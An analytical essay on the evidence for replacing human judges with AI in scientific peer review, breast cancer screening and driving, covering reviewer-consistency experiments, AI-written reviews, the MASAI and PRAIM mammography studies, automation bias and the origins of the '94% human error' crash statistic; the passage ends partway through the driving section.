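Referees look for errors in a paper, write comments that help authors improve it, and advise on whether it deserves publication. A good result for AI at one of these jobs is weak evidence that it would do well at the others, and the case for replacing people differs greatly between them.

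### Two committees for the same papers

The best evidence on publication decisions comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which has twice measured how consistently its reviewers judge the same submissions. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, gave a tenth of the papers to two committees that worked independently. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

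Most of the agreement between the two committees was about rejections. Both accepted 22 papers, but the second committee rejected half of the 44 papers that the first accepted, and the first rejected 21 of the 43 that the second accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment that used 882 papers. Neither committee knew that another was judging the same paper.

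| | Committee B accepted | Committee B did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed about 203 papers (23%). Between them they made 401 acceptances, and in 203 of those (50.6%) the other committee had rejected the paper, so an accepted paper had only about an even chance of being accepted again. If both committees had chosen at random at the same acceptance rate, the figure would have been about 77%, so they did much better than a lottery. Rejections were more stable, and about 15% of rejected papers would have been accepted on a second try.

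The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for the talks and highlighted slots reserved for the conference's best work, and the other picked 25. Only three papers were on both lists.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior committee members about the split decisions, and in 48% of the answers the members said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Some authors replied only to the reviewers of the copy with the better scores, which could have created disagreement artificially, but this can explain few of the 203 splits. It happened with 50 papers, and the conference accepted two of them, when it would normally have accepted any paper that one committee approved.

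It is less clear how much of reviewers' disagreement counts as error. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about a third of the time. Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half the variation in reviewers' recommendations to subjective opinion.

### Pairs of referees

Low agreement is also common outside NeurIPS. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17, where 0 means referees agree as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. The 2021 NeurIPS table gives a kappa of about 0.35 between committees. One would expect two committees to agree more than two individuals, because each committee combines several referees and a discussion.

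Kappa can make referees look less reliable than they are. Suppose two referees each recommend revision for 90 of 100 manuscripts and rejection for the other 10, and that they agree on 84 manuscripts. Their kappa is only 0.11, because chance alone would produce agreement on 82. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German medical journal, argues for other statistics for this reason. By those statistics, the journal's referees agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the finding that half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS would have been rejected by a second committee, because that finding doesn't rely on kappa.

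Referees also disagree about narrower matters. *Structured peer review* reports a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals in which referees answered a fixed list of questions about 107 manuscripts. Referees agreed at least partially most often on whether the manuscript flowed well (72%), and least often on whether the statistics were appropriate and well described (52%) and whether the data supported the conclusions (53%). When two referees disagree on either of the last two questions, at least one of them is often wrong.

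### Paid experts against Claude

Another possible reason to replace referees is that AI writes better reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tested this against strong human reviews. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are well paid, read the whole anonymised manuscript and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments. The study covered all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality as high or very high.

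Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions: with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and with a specially written prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, then compared the human and AI reviews of each manuscript, overall and in up to seven areas such as methods, framing and sources. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a useful safeguard: GPT-5.5 saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

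GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs and changed its choice in the other two when the order of the reviews changed, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former editors of major journals also judged ten pairs each without knowing which review came from an AI, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

King and Worthington also compared the claims in the reviews with the manuscripts. Claims were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) for the version of Claude without tools and in 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviewers. The AI reviews cited no invented sources.

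### Objections to the Harvard study

A win rate of nearly 100% raises the question of what the judge was rewarding. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the bioinformatician Heng Li objects to using one AI to judge another, citing work by Baumann and colleagues on how alike AI models think. If Claude and GPT-5.5 both favor long, orderly lists of points, GPT-5.5 will prefer Claude's reviews whether or not they are more useful.

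Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in an AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. These checks address style, but they can't rule out that the two models also favor the same kinds of criticism.

The editors are a better answer to the objection, but Li points out that they hadn't read the papers closely, and EconoTimes reports that they hadn't read them at all. An editor who hasn't read a paper closely can tell whether a review is clear, specific and polite, but not whether it missed the paper's main flaw. King and Worthington also gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscripts, and it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. That eases the concern about the AI judge but not the one about the editors. Thirty judgements is also a small sample.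 If they are treated as independent, they are compatible with a true preference for the AI review of anywhere from about 70% to 95%, though even 70% would be a clear win.

Erz (2026) raises other objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. The sample contained little qualitative research, a language model drew up the dimensions for comparing the reviews, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. But Erz has used language models on his own drafts for years, considers them excellent at reviewing papers, and credits King and Worthington with openly discussing most of the limitations. King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer, a conflict of interest that he and Worthington disclosed, but a finding that AI beats rapidPeer's reviewers is unlikely to promote the service.

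The count of wrong claims is probably the most persuasive result, because it depends less on taste. Still, a comment can be correct but trivial. Review comments are meant to improve papers, and King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved more after an AI review than after a human one.

### Comparisons that point in different directions

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, with conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human referees raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles at the medical journal BMJ Open. At a cardiology journal, Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who or what had written them. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

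Authors are in some ways better judges of reviews than editors because they know the paper. Li reports that authors in a study by Lemberger and colleagues rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, but acknowledges that authors may favour whichever review asks less of them. In the evaluation behind *CMU Paper Reviewer*, an AI reviewing tool, scientists judged every comment separately. On the full reviews, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the top-rated of several human reviewers on 48.6% of papers, a good result for a model that is now old.

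By far the largest test took place at AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference that reviewed its papers in late 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers sent for full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system checked each paper in five stages, including one for correctness and one for significance, then wrote a review, criticised it and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and the conference kept all its human reviewers.

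Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. They rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the difference was 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points they hadn't considered. On the other three criteria, they found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, to contain technical errors of their own and to make unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in the written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

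The survey was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews were by AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected the ratings. The result on technical errors also conflicts with King and Worthington's finding that their AI reviews made about a third as many wrong claims as the human ones. Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model than anything AAAI could have used, and the AAAI system had trouble reading some equations and tables. Respondents' impressions are weaker evidence than checking claims against a manuscript.

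The case for replacing people is already fairly strong for comments on a draft, at least in quantitative social science. AI review is cheap and quick, and authors can ignore bad comments. Ordinary journal review is different because authors have to answer every point, and Li once saw an AI produce more than 30 points for a paper he was reviewing. AAAI didn't require authors to answer its AI reviews, and Li found no study of how AI reviews affect the normal cycle of review and reply.

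### Finding planted errors

Researchers usually have no complete list of a manuscript's errors to check referees against, but they can plant errors to create a known set. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported a trial in which 607 referees for the BMJ received test papers, each containing nine major errors. The referees found an average of 2.6 in the first paper. Training made little difference to how many errors they found.

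Biswas and colleagues tested their AI system in a similar way. A language model inserted 783 flaws into papers that AAAI had accepted the year before, and another model judged whether the reviews caught them. The system caught 64%, compared with 43% for an AI working from a single prompt. It caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The stage devoted to significance had detected some of the significance flaws that the final review left out.

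The 64% can't be compared directly with the referees' 29%, because the errors, papers and fields were all different. A flaw that one language model writes may also be unusually easy for another to spot. Li describes a direct contest in which Brian and colleagues planted errors in clinical trials and checked who could find more. He accepts that finding errors is a strength of AI, but thinks the contest has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences.

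Even with these reservations, a journal that sends out papers without an AI check is probably letting through errors it could catch for a dollar. Whether it should still ask referees to look for errors depends on whether they find ones the AI misses. Among the AAAI committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. These opinions favour using both, but a better test would count the planted errors that referees found and the AI missed.

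Checking the AI's criticisms is a separate task that researchers have barely studied in peer review. At AAAI, only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The others may have ignored good criticism or rejected bad criticism, and the survey can't distinguish the two. Nobody has measured how often members catch the AI's wrong claims.

### Choosing what to publish

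The evidence for replacing people is weakest for decisions about whether to publish a paper. King and Worthington's experiment doesn't address those decisions, because rapidPeer tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a particular standard.

AI reviewers can be too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with experts' judgements. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised all the sound proposals but only 5% of the unsound ones, so it approved almost everything. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 56% of the unsound proposals but only 74% of the sound ones. That model is long out of date, but its sensitivity to wording matters because whoever writes the prompt partly sets the acceptance rate.

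AI reviewers can also disagree with one another as much as people do. *Research Analysis*, published on a personal website, compares three AI reviewers that scored the same papers on a six-point scale. On 49% of the papers, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. One reviewer's scores averaged 2.3 and another's 4.2, so much of the gap came from some reviewers being harsher overall. A journal could correct for that more easily than for disagreement about particular papers.

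Authors also have little to gain by tricking an AI tool that helps them improve a draft, but a researcher whose career depends on a publication might well try to trick one that accepts or rejects papers. Ananya (2026) reports in the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that such tools can be fooled.

AI models did poorly on a test of research judgement at Anthropic. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost every model scored close enough to 50% that its result could be explained by guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among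 the best models on general tests of agent tasks.

Baig and colleagues selected the pairs of proposals for agreement, so the human figure of 77% describes only the clearer cases, after researchers had discussed them. Researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and by a margin of at least two points out of five. Before the discussion, researchers agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so their first impressions of a proposal were nearly as unreliable as the models' judgments.

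The labels also record only preferences, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test is therefore weak evidence that people choose research well. But it does count against handing the choice to a model now, because it has yet to be shown that the models that write comments so well can also choose research well.

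King and Worthington would keep people in the decision. In one of their schemes, described by Turner, the journal publishes an official prompt. Authors use it to get an AI review, revise the paper, and submit the final review with a letter explaining where they disagree. The editor reads both alongside a second AI review from a private prompt, calls in human referees for hard cases, and makes the decision. Authors therefore check the first AI review. They know the paper best but have an obvious interest in dismissing criticisms of it, so the scheme depends on the editor noticing when they do.

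A conference that wanted to go further could test an AI committee the way NeurIPS tested its human ones. To pass, the AI committee would have to accept the same share of papers as the human committee, and about half of the papers it accepted would have to be ones the human committee also accepted. Overall agreement would be the wrong measure, because a program that rejected every paper would have matched a NeurIPS committee's decisions about 77% of the time in 2021, as often as the other committee did.

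## Radiology, where AI has replaced one of two human readers

Breast screening programmes learn about many of their mistakes, because a cancer that readers miss often causes symptoms within a few years. They have also gone further than courts or journals in removing human reviewers. In a large Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, but software replaced the second radiologist for more than nine women in ten. Screening found more cancers this way than with two radiologists.

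### Two readers for each mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray). If they find something suspicious, they can recall the woman for further tests or discuss the case at a consensus meeting first. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In a programme where double reading finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a single reader would miss about one in eleven of them.

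Two readers also miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives a detection rate of about 70% for the German programme, which uses double reading. Some of the remaining cancers were probably not visible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) studied interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with such cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). Signs are easier to see in hindsight, so this figure may overstate how often the readers were at fault.

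### Tiredness and rare targets

Reading mammograms seems likely to produce a vigilance decrement, because readers go through long batches of images and fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. If both readers tire towards the end of a batch and read it in the same order, they will be at their worst for the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a remedy at 46 English screening centres by having the second reader in the intervention group go through the batch in the opposite order.

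The remedy made no difference to how often screening found cancer or how often the two readers disagreed. Among nearly 1.2 million women, screening found cancer in 0.88% of the intervention group and 0.87% of the control group. The readers disagreed about roughly 3.4% of women in both groups, about four times the share found to have cancer.

Batches were short, with a median of 35 women, so the trial could have missed tiredness that sets in later. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's data to follow 360 readers through up to 200 mammograms since their last break of at least 20 minutes. The share of cancers they detected didn't change. They recalled fewer women as they went on (4.66% at the start and 3.24% at the 200th mammogram), mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The recall rate also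 fell when readers saw the women in reverse order, so it didn't fall because the more suspicious mammograms came first.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women had slightly less reassuring results, with correct recalls falling by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became less willing to recall women, rather than worse at recognising cancer. The result is good evidence against limiting these readers' sessions, but weaker evidence about people monitoring a machine that sets the pace, because these readers could set their own pace and choose when to take a break.

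The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, has more support. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms that showed cancer to the routine work of an American hospital. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% in a test session where half the mammograms showed cancer.

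Fifty cancers is a small sample, and radiologists may try harder in a test. An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues varied prevalence between 2% and 28% and found no effect on how well radiologists told normal from abnormal chest X-rays. That is compatible with Wolfe's explanation that rarity does not reduce this ability but makes people stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before they report a target.

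If that explanation is right, readers miss some cancers because of the mix of cases they see, and a screening programme can change that mix without removing the reader.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) changed that mix on purpose. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it:

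- One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read mammograms with a score of 10, about 7% of the total.
- For the 1% with the highest risk, the instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists saw the software's score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after looking at the images themselves. Radiologists made every decision to recall or clear a woman. The trial removed the second radiologist for scores of 1 to 9 and kept both for a score of 10.

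Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing the risk would make radiologists more alert when cancer was likely and less prone to false alarms when it wasn't. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, screening found cancer in one in 14 of those with a risk score of 10 and about one in 5,000 of those with scores of 1 to 7.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported detection and workload for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added the final results after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

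| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial passed its main test because the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

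The table also shows that screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm raises the measured sensitivity, but the woman may have treatment she didn't need. It is fairly reassuring that 53 of the extra cancers were invasive, and that there was no increase in the lowest grade of the most common non-invasive type, which is the grade most likely to be harmless.

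The remaining radiologists did more than approve the software's output. Among the first 39,996 women, they recalled only 189 of the 490 in the highest-risk group, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls by 35%, from 861 to 1,162. Some of those 301 may have had cancer, but most were probably spared needless tests.

MASAI is therefore strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can do at least as well as two without it. It can't show how much of the gain came from the scores rather than the marks, or what the software would have achieved alone. The trial also used one brand of software at one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists. Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening.

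### The German study and reading without a radiologist

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Radiologists in the study kept both human readers and added AI. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software rated as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

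After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. This is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the adjustment more than doubled the difference. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, which makes the AI software.

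PRAIM is more useful as evidence of how radiologists check the software. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right. The radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer.

Those figures allow a rough test of leaving mammograms tagged as normal unread. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated this for the 57% of mammograms with that tag, detection was still 16.7% higher than with two unaided radiologists, and recalls were 15% lower. In the AI group, this rule would have missed the 20 cancers and spared the other 1,885 women a recall. Readers recalled about 95 women for each of those cancers, compared with about seven per cancer in the study as a whole.

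The MASAI figures look similar. Only 6 of the first 244 cancers in the AI group were in women with scores of 1 to 7, whose mammograms made up about two-thirds of the readings radiologists still did. But the radiologists knew these scores were low and may have searched less carefully, so 6 could be an underestimate.

In another Swedish study, published by Karin Dembrower and colleagues in 2023, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The AI alone identified 246 women with cancer, two radiologists identified 250, and one radiologist with the AI identified 261. However, human readers still held a consensus meeting before recalling anyone, so even the result for AI alone included human judgement.

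In 2022 ChestLink, made by Oxipit, received European certification to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In mammography, the evidence for removing the second reader is stronger than the evidence for removing both. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results by early 2026, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. In that trial, at least one radiologist still read every woman's mammogram.

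### Wrong advice

A 2023 experiment suggests that the remaining reader may be a poor safeguard against AI errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion, along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

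This is a clear case of automation bias, and experience gave only partial protection. But only five of the radiologists were in the most experienced group, and the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the experiment. Choosing the exact point on a scale also takes finer judgement than deciding whether to recall someone.

Later results from real screening are less alarming. Radiologists in both MASAI and PRAIM rejected more than half of the software's strongest warnings. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias in MASAI because false positives didn't rise. Readers who trust the software too much might also miss cancers it scored as low risk, which a false-positive count wouldn't show, but the final results showed no noticeable rise in interval cancers either.

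In PRAIM, among mammograms tagged as normal, screening found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group, where the tag was hidden. Readers who saw the tag may have looked less carefully. The evidence for this is weak, because the counts are small (20 cancers and 25), radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, and they recalled slightly more of the women tagged as normal in the AI group. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely on the software more as they come to trust it.

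### Combining two opinions about one X-ray

People can also gain little from good advice because they combine it badly with what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays. They worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. In part of the experiment, they read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI, usually at least two weeks apart.

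The AI was CheXpert, a research model from 2019 that uses only the image. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average opinion of five chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI rated a disease as very unlikely, and fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

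To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The rule is easiest to apply with odds (a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1). A radiologist who follows the rule multiplies her own odds that a patient has the disease by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the AI's answer is among patients with the disease than among those without it. Because she has already seen the X-ray, she should use the ratio for patients who look the same to her.

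The estimates suggest that radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.26, when the correct weight is 1, and gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of theirs, though both came largely from the same image.

In an invented example, a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray. Half of patients with such a shadow have the disease, so her estimate is 50%. The AI's estimate is 25%.

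1. If she treats the AI as independent, she notices that 25% is well above the usual 10%. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying her own odds of 1 to 1 by 3 gives 75%.
2. But the AI has used the same shadow. Suppose that among patients with this kind of shadow, the AI gives 25% to 20 of every 100 who have the disease and 50 of every 100 who don't. The correct probability is then 20 out of 70, or 29%. For a patient with this shadow, 25% is a reassuring answer.
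3. If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, she multiplies her odds by 3 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.33, and arrives at 57%. She has moved in the wrong direction, though less far than she would have with full weight.

Now suppose the AI estimates a 1% probability of disease, and that it gives this estimate for 2 of every 100 patients with the shadow who have the disease and 20 of every 100 who don't. The correct probability is 2 out of 22. The table compares the results.

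| AI's estimate | Her estimate alone | Correct combination | Treating the AI as independent, full weight | Treating the AI as independent, weight 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 8% | 35% |
| 25% | 50% | 29% | 75% | 57% |

When the AI is confident, ignoring the overlap does little harm, but underweighting the AI loses most of the gain. When the AI is uncertain, ignoring the overlap makes her estimate worse than it was without help. The radiologists in the study behaved roughly as if a missed disease were twice as bad as a false alarm. By that standard, she should order further tests when the probability of disease is above one in three. She would order them in both cases, but if she combined her estimate with the AI's correctly, she would order them in neither.

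This is why Agarwal and colleagues would rarely give a case to a radiologist with AI. The AI does better alone when its estimate is confident, because the radiologist's input makes the answer less accurate, and radiologists do better without seeing the estimate when it is uncertain. In their calculation for one group of lung findings, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to 51% of cases, mostly without AI. Many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own reading, so training could change these results.

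The experiment supports removing people from some cases, but it also shows that radiologists can use information the AI didn't have. Seeing a patient's clinical history brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough. The history was left out of the AI's training for practical and privacy reasons, so a newer system that also reads it could remove the radiologists' advantage.

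Assisted radiologists may have done so well in MASAI because the software changed how many people read each mammogram and marked places to look at again. A radiologist can check a marked place more easily than a bare probability. The radiologists also learned what happened to the women they recalled, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that this experience may explain why the advantage in detection grew from 20% in the first report to 29% in the whole trial.

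### Losing the skill to work alone

Even if AI assistance helps doctors now, it could leave them less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

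Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop can't be explained by beginners who had never learned to work without AI.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may have differed too. In the later period, doctors who used AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate without AI. Since AI usually increases detection, this suggests that something besides loss of skill lowered the rates. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

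Randomised trials have shown that AI helps while it is switched on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in colonoscopy and breast screening. To test whether doctors lose skill, a trial would need to randomly assign them to work with or without AI for a year or more, keep their workloads similar, and then compare their performance without it. Until such a trial is done, a hospital that relies on its doctors to take over when the software fails has good reason to schedule some sessions without the software and track what the doctors find.

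## Road crashes blamed on human error, and the people who supervise automated cars

Breast screening programmes have mostly kept at least one radiologist to read each woman's scans, but some taxis now drive with nobody behind the wheel. People often argue for replacing drivers by saying that human error causes 94% of crashes, a figure taken from a US government survey that measured something else. There is now much better evidence about driverless cars. Supervising an automated car is a different job from driving, and the evidence on how well people do it is worse.

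### Where the 94% figure comes from

Between 2005 and 2007, researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, investigated 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. For each crash they normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the collision. This is often the last failure in a longer chain. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) reports that the critical reason lay with the driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, with the vehicle in 2% and with the environment in 2%. It was unknown in the rest.

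In the same summary, NHTSA warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". The method also made researchers more likely to assign the critical reason to drivers than to cars or roads. They did not inspect vehicles in detail, so they mostly noticed faults visible from outside, such as bad tyres. A badly designed junction has usually been there for years, so it is rarely the last thing to go wrong before a crash, and road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of an estimated 2.2 million crashes.

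Officials often left the warning out. Vice quotes an NHTSA web page that called the 94% "one critical and tragic fact" behind the promise of automated vehicles. Streetsblog found the claim on the Iowa transport department's website, and the department's traffic director defended it as a way of generalising the results. NHTSA's Jack Danielson used a version of it before a House committee in July 2017. Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis, used milder wording in its 2017 safety report, saying that 94% of crashes "involve" human choice or error. One citizen cited the figure to Maine's legislature to argue that vehicle safety inspections don't make roads safer.

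Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal board that investigates crashes. In January 2022 she called the figure misleading and asked the Transportation Department to stop using it, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she said her investigators look at the vehicle, the road and the regulators as well as the road user.

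In 2020 Alexandra Mueller, Jessica Cicchino and David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, re-examined the survey's crashes. They estimated that an automated car would avoid about a third of them just by perceiving better than people and never being drunk or drowsy. To avoid most of the others, designers would also have to make the car prioritize safety over speed and convenience.

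### One crash with three faults

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). A badly designed bend hides a line of stopped traffic until the car is 65 metres away. The brakes are worn, so the car needs 40 metres to stop instead of 30. The driver looks at a phone for half a second (10 metres) and then takes a second to react (20 metres).

| | Distance needed to stop | Distance available | Crash? |
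|---|---|---|---|
| All three faults | 70 m | 65 m | Yes |
| Driver doesn't look at the phone | 60 m | 65 m | No |
| Brakes are good | 60 m | 65 m | No |
| Redesigned bend gives a longer view | 70 m | 80 m | No |

A researcher would probably record the glance at the phone as the critical reason. In 100 crashes like this one, the share attributed to human error would be 100%. But either good brakes or a better bend would also have prevented all 100.

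The share of crashes blamed on human error also doesn't show how well an automated car would do. A car that reacts in one second would stop in time, even with worn brakes, but one that needs an extra half second to recognise stopped traffic would crash just as the driver did.

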